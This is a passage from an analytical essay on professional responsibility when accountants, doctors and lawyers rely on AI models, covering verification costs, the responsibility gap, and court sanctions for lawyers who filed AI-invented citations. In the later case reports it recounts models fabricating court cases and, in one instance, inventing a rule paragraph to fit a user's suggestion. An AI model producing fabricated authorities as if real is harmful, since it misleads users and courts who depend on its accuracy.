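People who trust professionals more than models can accept that both are inconsistent but argue that human failures are better understood. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* makes this point about medicine, where doctors from different specialties may reasonably reach different conclusions but can explain their reasoning and put the disagreement in context. An accountant who knows that a junior colleague rushes on Fridays can check Friday's work more closely.

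A supervisor who relies on her experience with colleagues may also misjudge where a model will be unreliable. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gave clinicians and models the same medical cases in different formats. The clinicians agreed with one another most on text written by people and least on summaries, whereas the format changes had the opposite effect on agreement among the models. Models may also make more severe errors than people. In the study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, several models confused the lowest risk category with the highest, which none of the doctors did.

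But human judgment is less transparent than this reply suggests. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders and decided who should receive a certificate that gives access to disability benefits. Their decisions had no significant relationship to how well they thought each person could function. The same was true of the models. An expert who could explain each decision eloquently might still struggle to explain that pattern. Posner likewise describes a gap between the reasons judges publish and how they actually decide.

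Many professions also lack good records of ordinary human error, so it may seem better understood than AI error partly because it is more familiar. In a comment on Mondaq, a legal news site, a lawyer asks how often lawyers before AI cited cases they hadn't fully read, or missed relevant ones. The lawyer notes that without that baseline, professionals might even have become more accurate with AI and not know it.

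Another reply is that a model repeats the same error for all its users. Suppose 1,000 accountants, each with one client, have an independent 2% chance of misclassifying a deposit. About 20 clients will get wrong accounts. Now suppose they all rely on one model instead, and there is a 2% chance that it always misclassifies deposits. Probably no client will be affected, but if the model does have this fault, all 1,000 will be. Each client faces the same risk in both cases. The difference matters mainly to insurers, banks and regulators, who can cope with 20 bad sets of accounts more easily than with 1,000.

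Shared errors do harm the individual client in one way, by making second opinions less useful. When the doctors in the 2017 survey were divided about a service, 38% prioritized advice on diet, exercise or weight, compared with only 8.8% of the simulated doctors in the experiment by Avnat and colleagues. A patient who saw three of the real doctors would have had about a 76% chance that at least one would raise the subject, if their choices were independent. Asking the same model three times would probably help much less. The models were more consistent than the doctors partly because they neglected useful advice more often, though several chose services that added more years of life on average than the doctors' choices did.

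Using a different model for the second opinion may not solve this. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three models judged which of two answers was better, and all three disagreed with a human user's vote in 15.8% of cases. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened in 3.5% of cases. The paper warns that this doesn't prove the models share errors, because each case had only one human vote, and three competent models would all disagree with a user who made an odd choice.

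Shared errors are also easier to correct. Once somebody discovers that a model misclassifies deposits, the company can correct it for all its users, or the users can add a check for deposits. Correcting one accountant's mistake doesn't help the other 999 accountants. Whether shared errors are worse than scattered ones therefore depends largely on how soon somebody notices the shared ones.

### The verification-value paradox

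The lease example assumes that checking takes less than a third as much effort as doing the work. If checking took nearly as much effort, there would be little point in using a model for anything that needed a check. Yuvaraj (2025), a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that this is often true in legal practice. Models have no built-in connection to the facts and don't reveal how they reach their answers, while lawyers must be honest with the court and not mislead it. Yuvaraj concludes that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand, so the net value is often negligible.

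*Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. It accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts and doesn't say that lawyers should never use it.

LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an article that supports Yuvaraj, gives a hypothetical example in which a model does legal research that would have taken a lawyer ten hours and returns 25 citations. The lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the point it is cited for, which the article estimates could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per case. At five minutes per case, checking would take about two hours, and delegating would save nearly eight. The example shows how the paradox could arise, but its conclusion depends entirely on a checking time that nobody has measured.

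Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), written by a legal practitioner, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes. It argues that verification isn't new work, because lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent first draft is faster than starting from a blank page. This is a fair point about cases the lawyer would have had to read anyway. If she would have spent four of her ten hours reading them, using the model didn't add those four hours.

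A commenter replied that human research starts from real cases, while a lawyer can waste a long time looking for one that a model has made up. He added that whoever checks the work also has to find what the model left out. Made-up cases may be a smaller problem than he suggests, because legal databases have tools for checking citations, but omissions are harder to deal with.

Taken literally, Yuvaraj's hypothesis seems too strong. A lawyer needs about the same time to check a lease summary whether the model produced it in ten seconds or ten minutes, so faster drafting doesn't by itself make checking slower. But it may increase the amount each lawyer has to check. The Mondaq comment describes how this could happen. Clients expect lower fees because of AI, so each lawyer takes on more work, and careful review becomes harder to fit in. The total time spent checking could then rise with efficiency,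 as Yuvaraj predicts, or the quality of checking could fall.

To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to time both drafting and checking, and make sure that the final work was at least as good. The evidence so far doesn't meet that standard. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models helped law students draft documents faster, but that finding involved much older models and doesn't show how much time a practising lawyer saves today after full verification. The paper also reports that a public defenders' office tried generative models and ran into failures that were unacceptable in such high-stakes work. In interviews it cites, 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

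In a recent calculation that included both time and accuracy, Huang and colleagues used existing data on a clinician who diagnosed 38 patients from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's answers. With the AI, the average time per case fell by about a third. But the clinician got every finding right in only 15 cases, compared with 17 when working alone and 14 for the AI alone. The researchers estimated that checking the AI's answer took 62% as long as diagnosing a case from scratch.

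Checking didn't cancel out all the time this clinician saved by using AI. But the saving is weak evidence about the paradox, because the checking corrected very few errors and the results were slightly worse than without AI. The estimate that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors rests on a difference of one case, and Huang and colleagues use the exercise to illustrate their model, not to test it. Reading X-rays is also quite unlike legal research. For now, the paradox is a plausible warning about work that takes nearly as long to check as to do, but there is little reason to extend it to everything lawyers do.

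### Tasks that are cheap to check

The effort needed to check a model's work depends largely on the kind of error. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the output, from errors of omission, where something is missing. If the model gives the wrong renewal date for the lease, the lawyer can find the mistake by looking at the renewal clause. If the model leaves out a clause that lets the landlord end the lease early, she has to read the whole lease to notice, because nothing in the summary indicates the omission. In the formulas, v is then close to c, and the model saves her almost nothing.

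The same document can need both quick and slow checks. Confirming that 25 cited cases exist is quick, and confirming that they support the argument takes longer. Confirming that the model hasn't missed a more important case may mean repeating the research.

Law Journal Newsletters (2026) instead ties verification to the stakes, describing it as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't separate how much harm a mistake would do from how easy the work is to check. A lawyer can skim a list of ideas for a seminar because mistakes in it do little harm. But high-stakes work can also be quick to check if there is a clear test for it. For example, she can check the total of a client's bill, even one for millions, by having software add the items again.

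Calculations are the simplest example. The models in the study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues were almost perfect at finding the relevant facts in patients' notes, but often made mistakes when they calculated the risk and applied the thresholds. When the researchers used a spreadsheet to do the calculation from the models' extracted facts for the 20 patients who needed it, agreement with the cardiologists rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. A clinic could therefore use a model to find the facts, have ordinary software do the calculation, and focus its checks on the facts.

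*Closing the Loop* (2026) extends this idea to legal reasoning. It proposes that a model should suggest arguments and a separate program should reject any that it can't verify, as proof-checking software does in mathematics. The model's inconsistency would then matter much less, because a bad suggestion would only delay the work until the model produced another. But the program can check only what somebody has translated into formal rules. It might prove that a tenant who gave notice on 1 March met a 90-day deadline, but it couldn't determine whether the model had copied the date correctly from the letter, or whether a court would find the notice clear enough.

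The lawyer with the lease could have the model list the dates, rents and notice periods, each with its clause number. She could then check every entry against the lease in a few minutes. She would still have to read the lease herself to find what else the tenant should worry about.

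## Whether responsibility can be handed over

If a lawyer has a model summarize a lease and the summary gives the wrong renewal date, the tenant will complain to her. Delegation between people is similar. When a partner in an accounting firm sends a trainee to count a client's stock, she hands over the task and some authority, such as permission to enter the warehouse and question the staff. She remains accountable for her choice of trainee, her instructions and her supervision.

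When a partner gives a count to a trainee, the trainee becomes accountable too, because the partner can make him explain a wrong count and discipline him for it. Delegating to a person therefore adds a second accountable person without releasing the first. If the partner gives the count to a model instead, she remains just as accountable, but no one else becomes accountable with her.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines delegation more broadly, as a series of decisions about who does which task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Its framework covers both people and AI agents, whether they give the task or receive it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that handle money, lists the framework's nine requirements for safe delegation, which include monitoring, control of permissions,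 proof that the task is complete and a way to undo it, and notes that the framework leaves the implementation open. Engineers can build monitoring and permission controls, but accountability is harder to build because an agent has nothing to lose, whatever its permissions.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a technical proposal for identifying agents, separates responsibility from permission. It uses "ownership" for the link between an agent and the person responsible for it, and "delegation" for the agent's temporary right to act. The owner issues a digital credential that names the agent and expires at a set time, but she can cancel it earlier if the agent misbehaves. If the accountant let her agent's permission to post entries expire on Friday evening, she would still be responsible for what it posted on Thursday. Her client could learn from such a record whom to ask, but not whether that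 person had any real control over the agent.

### Why a model can't be accountable

*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the words "a computer can never be held accountable". IBM concluded that a computer must never make a management decision.

The scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability helps to show whether responsibility can be handed over. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) quotes it in a discussion of public officials. An accountable person has to explain and justify her conduct to a forum, such as a court or a professional body. The forum can question her and pass judgment, and she may face consequences.

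A model can answer questions about its work, though its answers may not describe how it produced it. But it can't face consequences in any useful sense, because it has no money to compensate a client, no licence to lose and no career to damage. No one can imprison a company either, but a court can fine it and a regulator can stop it trading. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) criticises the way people blame human operators, but accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because holding machines to account doesn't serve justice or the public good in the same way.

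Some philosophers are more open to the idea of responsible machines. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technological entities. His *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) examines how people can and cannot hold machines responsible. A defender of this view could point out that people stop trusting a model after a bad error and that its developer may retrain it, much as an employer corrects a clerk. But retraining doesn't compensate the client, and there is little reason to think that the prospect of it makes a model more careful in the way that the prospect of losing a licence makes people more careful.

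Another proposal is "electronic personhood", under which the law would treat an AI system as a person. The system could have its own fund to pay for harm it caused, but a person or company would have to supply the money and so would still bear the cost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that legal changes of this kind may fail to address the need for people to keep some moral responsibility for what AI systems do.

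### The responsibility gap

If a model can't answer for its errors, the people who built it or used it are the obvious alternative. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can fairly answer for them. In outline, his argument runs:

1. People can fairly blame someone for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict what it will do in a particular case, so they lack that knowledge and control.
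3. So when the machine does harm, people can't fairly blame anybody.

Matthias thinks it is clear who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. If someone burns down their own house while using a candle normally, people blame them. If the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer, because nobody expects candles to explode. An operating manual makes the operator responsible by describing what the machine will do, which lets her control it.

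Machines that learn don't fit this rule. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since it left the factory and that nobody could have predicted this delay. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

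Unlike Matthias's elevator, language models don't usually learn from each request. But Matthias also points out that nobody can read what a neural network has learned by looking inside it, so people have to test it and watch what it does. This is true of language models too, and randomness makes any single answer even harder to predict. The accountant could not have known that Thursday's summary would count the £6,000 deposit as March income.

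Matthias's rule for ordinary machines also works badly for models that come with a general warning. If a developer tells users only that its model can make mistakes, every mistake is within the specification, and the rule would make the accountant responsible for all of them. But she can't tell from the warning which pages will be wrong, so it gives her very little of the control that would justify holding her responsible.

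### Errors of a foreseeable kind

In a footnote, Matthias rejects the objection that people can predict a machine's errors statistically, even if they can't predict each one. He says that knowing 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible.

Someone who delegates a task can be responsible for a mistake even if they couldn't have predicted when it would happen. Suppose a surgeon knows that a colleague is excellent but lapses at random, about once in fifty operations. She asks him to count the swabs before she closes a wound, he miscounts, and she leaves one inside the patient. She couldn't have known that he would lapse today, but she knew that he would lapse eventually, and she could have asked a nurse to count again. People can fairly blame her for relying on a single count, though not for failing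 to predict this error.

The accountant is in a similar position if she sends every summary unread. She can easily predict that some pages will put income in the wrong month, even if she can't predict which ones or by how much. Matthias comes close to accepting this point in another footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without an adequate warning. He treats that as a separate matter, but holding the manufacturer responsible also means blaming someone for an earlier decision that made errors likely, rather than for the error itself.

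Replacing the surgeon's colleague with a model would make two differences. First, the colleague shares the blame for the miscount because he knew about his lapses and could have asked for help. A model can't share the blame, but that doesn't make the surgeon's own mistake any worse, so some of the blame may fall on nobody, as Matthias feared. Second, the colleague could lose his licence, which gives him a reason to be careful and the surgeon a reason to trust him. With a model, she can rely only on its record and whatever checks she adds.

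If the patient is bleeding and nobody else can count, relying on the colleague is reasonable. Matthias gives the similar example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no senior pathologist. He rejects having an expert verify every diagnosis, because if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. This argument is good for a remote clinic but weak for most offices, where the user is often like the lawyer with the lease, an expert herself who can often check a summary faster than she could write one.

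Blaming people for the decision to rely on a model also has the awkward consequence that the amount of blame won't always match the amount of harm. If two accountants each send a bank a page they haven't read, and only one page is wrong, they have been equally careless. The one whose page is wrong may have to compensate a client, but it's hard to say why she deserves more blame than the other.

Sometimes relying on a model isn't careless. If the accountant has a model sort 2,000 receipts, and her client has agreed to accept about forty £5 mistakes in return for a lower fee, nobody is to blame for those mistakes. This is technically a responsibility gap, but not a troubling one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a similar view from the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. Society accepts this if the builders took all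 reasonable precautions. For AI, Simpson and Müller would require the failure rate to be as low as technology allows and the risk to each person to be as small as possible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that the comparison with bridges assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because engineers have settled standards of care for bridges and nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI. The receipts are an easy case because the accountant knows both the error rate and the cost of an error. If a lawyer has to guess both, neither she nor a critic can easily show whether she was careful.

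### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias's gap is only one of four. The table applies their distinctions mainly to the accountant's work.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for doing wrong | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the error |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | The accountant can't tell her client why the model counted the deposit as income |
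| Public accountability | Officials explaining their decisions to the public | A tax office relies on a contractor that won't reveal how its system works |
| Active responsibility | Preventing harm before it happens | A manager buys the tool without asking who would suffer from its errors |

The four gaps are worth separating because closing one may leave the others open. If the accountant records what she checked on each page, she can give her client a proper account of her own work, even when nobody is to blame for the error. Her record won't show why the model went wrong. Neither would compensation from the developer, which also might not make the manager more careful next time.

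These gaps can also arise without learning machines. Large organisations have always had the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it's hard to blame any of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes this worse by adding contributors and making their combined work harder to understand. They worry that people who can always find an excuse will have less reason to prevent harm, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation. They propose designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to human reasons and suits what people can actually do, but they leave the details to later research.

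*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption, behind much of this debate, that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Tigard therefore disagrees both with pessimists who want to scale back or halt AI and with optimists who think they can bridge the gap. He may be right that people will adapt their ideas of responsibility to new machines, but they could do so unfairly, by blaming whoever happens to be closest.

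### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame for its failure. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which had clogged and set off the accident.

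The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots let the plane stall. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The pilots also couldn't tell from the controls what each other was doing. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish objects that pilots now share control with computers, but responsibility hasn't changed to match.

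Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes. She chose a few famous accidents and studied public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so her cases show how blame can be misplaced but not how often it is.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians could learn that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain.

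An accountant who reads a fluent but wrong summary may also see no sign of trouble. But the Therac-25 had a software defect, while a model that gets 5% of summaries wrong may be performing as its developer expects. If investigators find no defect, they could easily blame only the person who sent the email.

### When it is fair to blame someone for relying on a model

Blaming someone for relying on a model is fair only if she had a real choice. She must have known, or been able to find out, roughly how often it fails. She must also have had the time, skill and authority to check its work or do the job another way. An accountant who runs her own practice can usually arrange this, but a junior employee whose manager orders her to use the tool may not be able to. In that case the manager decided to rely on the model, so he deserves most of the blame for foreseeable kinds of error.

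Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar problem in the armed forces. Soldiers using an AI weapon may know exactly what the law requires but still break it, because they have too little training or haven't learned to resist pressure from their superiors. Reminding them of their duties wouldn't solve this.

An order doesn't excuse everything, though. If the junior notices that the deposit is in the wrong month and sends the page anyway, she is partly to blame for the result. She is also to blame if she tells the client she has checked a page she hasn't read. Whether she should have refused the order altogether depends on how serious the likely harm was and what she stood to lose by refusing. It's easier to expect a senior accountant with savings to refuse than a trainee in her first month.

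Now suppose an employer gives her ten minutes to approve a hundred outputs. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can check only five. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, the batch will contain about five errors, and on average 4.75 of them will be among the outputs she has no time to check. The employer can work this out too. If he later blames her for the errors that got through, he is using her as a moral crumple zone.

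A reviewer who is given only ten minutes, enough to check five of a hundred items, would be at fault for approving all hundred without comment, because other people will take her approval to mean that somebody has looked at them. If she approves the five she has checked and returns the other 95 with an explanation, she has done what she reasonably can. A partner who allows himself only ten minutes because he wants to leave early does not have the excuse that someone else set the limit, although he would miss just as many errors.

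### The judge who tossed a coin

People also answer for how they reach a result, even if nobody can show that the result was wrong. The Virginia judge whom Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare to an unstable model is an example, though his case was more complicated than the comparison suggests. Two parents couldn't agree on who should have the preferred part of a holiday with their child, so Judge Shull tossed a coin in the courtroom to decide (Justice Keenan, 2007, *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*).

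The coin toss was one of three charges against him. In a different case, he had twice told a woman to lower her trousers in court so that he could see a wound, and had phoned a hospital about her during a recess. The Virginia Supreme Court therefore didn't remove him for the coin toss alone, but it treated the toss as serious misconduct in its own right. It objected to "games of chance in serious matters without regard to the evidence or applicable law", as quoted in Bdaily's *Judge sacked after coin toss verdict* (2007).

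Shull said he wanted to encourage the parents to settle the matter themselves and to show them that his own decision would be just as random. He also argued that neither parent had objected, but later admitted that tossing the coin was wrong. Perhaps either parent could reasonably have had the child for the holiday, but they were still entitled to a decision based on the evidence, and the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on it.

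By the same reasoning, an accountant who sends a bank a page she hasn't read has let her client down even if every figure turns out to be right. Her method matters because the client usually can't judge the figures himself and is paying for her care. But a model that gets 95% of summaries right is clearly responding to what is in the ledger, even if chance affects some of its answers, so using an inconsistent model isn't always like tossing a coin.

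The comparison is closer for the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme studied. GPT-4o matched the actual court's decision 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%, so none of these 2024 models did much better than a coin toss, and one did worse. But the models also produced legal analysis. A judge who tested that analysis against the evidence and reached her own conclusion would be deciding the case on its merits, while a judge who read only the name of the winner would be doing something much closer to what Shull did.

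### Responsibility for building the model

Developers have far more control over a model than a junior employee who has to use it. In the law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring engineers to have a licence to build commercial AI products, as doctors must to practise medicine. Engineers would have to complete standard training, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical rules. An engineer who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose her livelihood.

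Sharma's main example is the AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to help hospitals deal with COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and released some within four weeks. Researchers later found basic errors in the tools' training or testing and judged none ready for real patients, although hospitals were already using some. Sharma thinks the underlying problem is that engineers either don't know how to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to. A licence would give engineers a professional duty to weigh against their employer's wishes.

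Licensing engineers would give them something to lose when a model is badly made. It could also help with the active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, since they report that engineers are often unsure whether to act as scientists, technicians or business people. But many engineers work on each model, so it could still be hard to decide whose licence should be at risk.

Licensing would do less about ordinary inconsistency. Skipping basic tests may be malpractice, but a careful engineer could follow every rule and still produce a model that makes a mistake once in a hundred summaries. She also can't know that an accountant plans to send those summaries to a bank without reading them. Developers can fairly be held responsible for finding out how often their model fails at the kinds of work they sell it for, and for telling users. Without those figures, the accountant has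 little basis for deciding when to rely on the model, and clients have less reason to blame the accountant for deciding badly.

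## Who answers for AI errors in professional practice

Courts have already ruled on who is responsible when a professional relies on a model's mistake. Most of these rulings concern lawyers, partly because their mistakes are unusually easy to prove. Models sometimes invent court cases, and anyone can look up whether a case exists. Judges in the United States and England largely agree that lawyers must check a document before submitting it to a court, whoever or whatever wrote it.

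### Signing without reading

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge Castel decided in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata was suing the airline because a serving cart had hit his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's request to dismiss the claim, and the reply cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than 25 years, signed the reply under penalty of perjury. LoDuca trusted Schwartz and had read the reply for flow and grammar without looking at any of the cases.

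Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. The lawyers were at fault for not checking its output, because Rule 11 of the federal court rules makes lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. They made things worse after Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases. Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them, and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. The firm shared the penalty because Rule 11 normally holds a firm responsible for its lawyers' violations.

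Courts expect lawyers to check a brief before signing it, not just to accept the consequences of a mistake. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases in the brief didn't exist. Judge Failla held that he would have broken Rule 11 even if his explanation were true, because he had submitted cases without reading them.

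The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. It calls for managers to set clear policies on AI, and the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. Vaquill, a legal data vendor, notes that the Opinion gives no figure for how much checking is enough. Courts have left lawyers little discretion over checking citations. In *Farris* (2026), where a lawyer had used a research tool made for the profession, a US appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal-technology company supplies the tool.

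### Supervisors who didn't know

England's High Court set out the same duty in June 2025 in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), a ruling on two cases. In the first, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, wrote the legal grounds for a man's claim that Haringey council should give him temporary housing. She cited five cases that didn't exist. She also wrote that the council had to house him while it reviewed its decision, although the statute only permits it to do so.

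When the council's solicitor couldn't find the cases, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". Haringey Law Centre, which had instructed her, sent it almost unchanged. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to each pay the council £2,000.

Nobody established whether Forey had used AI. She denied doing so knowingly, but said she might have picked up AI summaries from search results. Sharp thought that Forey had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either could be contempt of court, but the court decided not to start contempt proceedings. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases he cited didn't exist. Law360's *England and Wales High Court rebukes lawyers for non-existent AI-generated authorities* (2025) reports that Sharp rebuked both lawyers and referred the matter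 to their regulators.

Under Sharp's ruling, lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation, before using them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. Sharp also wanted the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, and warned that courts would ask whether they had. But she cleared the law centre's paralegal completely, because the paralegal had referred everything to her supervisor or to Forey and done what her supervisor told her.

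Less than a year later, a court applied the duty to two supervisors who did not know that anyone had used AI. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Judge Mullen (2026) was handling a routine request to transfer insolvency cases because the practitioner in charge was moving to a new firm. The draft order would also have released that practitioner from liability for his work as a liquidator. Mullen asked Pinsent Masons, the law firm that filed the request, what power the court had to grant that release.

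A junior solicitor, known in the judgment only as Lawyer A, asked an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program first cited Rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which is about inspecting court files. When Lawyer A suggested Rule 12.37 instead, the program accepted this and produced a nonexistent paragraph, 12.37(5), that gave the court exactly the power in question. It also repeatedly advised Lawyer A to check the wording on the government's legislation website, which Lawyer A apparently never did.

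Ten days later, Lawyer A asked for the exact wording again and got the same text. The match was weak evidence that the wording was real, because the program could repeat the invented paragraph from earlier in the conversation. When the program returned a warning against presenting a paraphrase as a quotation, Lawyer A removed only the quotation marks and sent the letter nine minutes later.

Two supervisors had approved the letter. Steven Cottee, the partner, assumed the quotation was accurate. Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, only skimmed the letter because Cottee had already checked it. Either could have found the error by looking up one paragraph, as Mullen did.

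Mullen then asked where the quotation had come from, and Lawyer A used the program to draft the answer. When Lawyer A pasted in the real rule, the program responded that the quotation didn't exist and that the firm should admit this frankly. Lawyer A instead asked it to explain why the firm had referred to the rule, and told Poulton that the text was a summary. Poulton approved a letter that called the text a summary, which misled the court a second time.

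Mullen accepted that Cottee and Poulton hadn't meant to mislead anyone, but publicly admonished them and the firm. Solicitors have a duty not to mislead the court, and supervisors remain accountable for the work of the people they supervise. The firm had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. Mullen considered contempt proceedings against Lawyer A, who had given no evidence, but thought them disproportionate and left the matter to the regulator.

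UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) calls this an unfortunate case of delegation in which the work finally reached an AI system. Lawyer A was the last person in the chain, but the public blame fell on those with authority, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. This seems fair if the test is whether they had a real choice, because both supervisors had the skill to check the rule within minutes.

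### Penalties for the cover-up

Mullen suggested that he might have taken no further action if the firm had explained the first letter honestly and apologised. Other judges have taken a similar view, and some of the heavier penalties were for what lawyers did after someone questioned their citations. The table draws mainly on Vaquill's summaries of US rulings.

| Case | Penalty | What the lawyers did after the error |
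|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | $5,000 | Stood by the fake cases and filed fake excerpts |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Suspension, 90 days of it served | Didn't alert the court and falsely blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | $110,204, the largest in the US data | Deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | $2,500 | Wasn't forthcoming with the court |
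| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension | Asked to correct the filing without disclosing AI use |

National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a lawyer with 40 years' experience who used Microsoft's Copilot to find cases for a motion and didn't check that they existed. He admitted his mistake and expressed remorse, and the court ordered only some training.

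These penalties mainly enforce accountability, which makes sense because a judge can forgive a wrong citation more easily than a false account of where it came from. As a result, though, the size of a fine doesn't reliably indicate how careless the original work was.

The loss doesn't always fall on the person at fault. In *Flycatcher*, Failla entered judgment against a client because of its lawyer's filings. Eight months later, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, but that money didn't go to his client. A client in this position may be able to sue its lawyer for negligence, and Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) predicts more such claims in England after the Pinsent Masons case.

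Lawyers may also be held responsible for documents they did not sign. According to CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, England's High Court has signalled that any lawyer connected with false AI-generated authorities risks a misconduct referral or even contempt, including when the document does not name the lawyer and no one paid for the work.

A court may also deny legal fees to a party whose lawyers miss an opponent's false citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations. It refused to award legal fees to the opposing side, whose lawyers hadn't reported the false citations and had apparently learned of them only from the court. This is much milder than a fine and doesn't make anyone responsible for an opponent's mistakes, but it gives lawyers a financial reason to read what the other side files.

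### What the case counts measure

Charlotin's database grew from 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) to 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. The latest total includes 1,492 cases from the United States, 885 of which involve people representing themselves.

Vaquill counted the US entries that involve a lawyer and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. If this year's pace continues, the 2026 total will be about 465, more than twice the 2025 total. Sud.ua's *Canadian Lawyer Fined $31,000 for Fabricated AI Court Precedents* (2026) reports that Courtready, which keeps a separate count for Canada, found 7 decisions in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026, about four-fifths of them involving people without lawyers.

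These totals measure detection as well as error. A false citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin hears of the ruling. He told NPR that he suspected there were many more cases. Mullen's case could easily have gone unnoticed. The application had no opponent to check the letter, and Mullen looked up the rule only because he knew that part of the law well and was surprised by the quotation. As more judges and opponents look for fake citations, the count will rise even if lawyers make no more mistakes than before.

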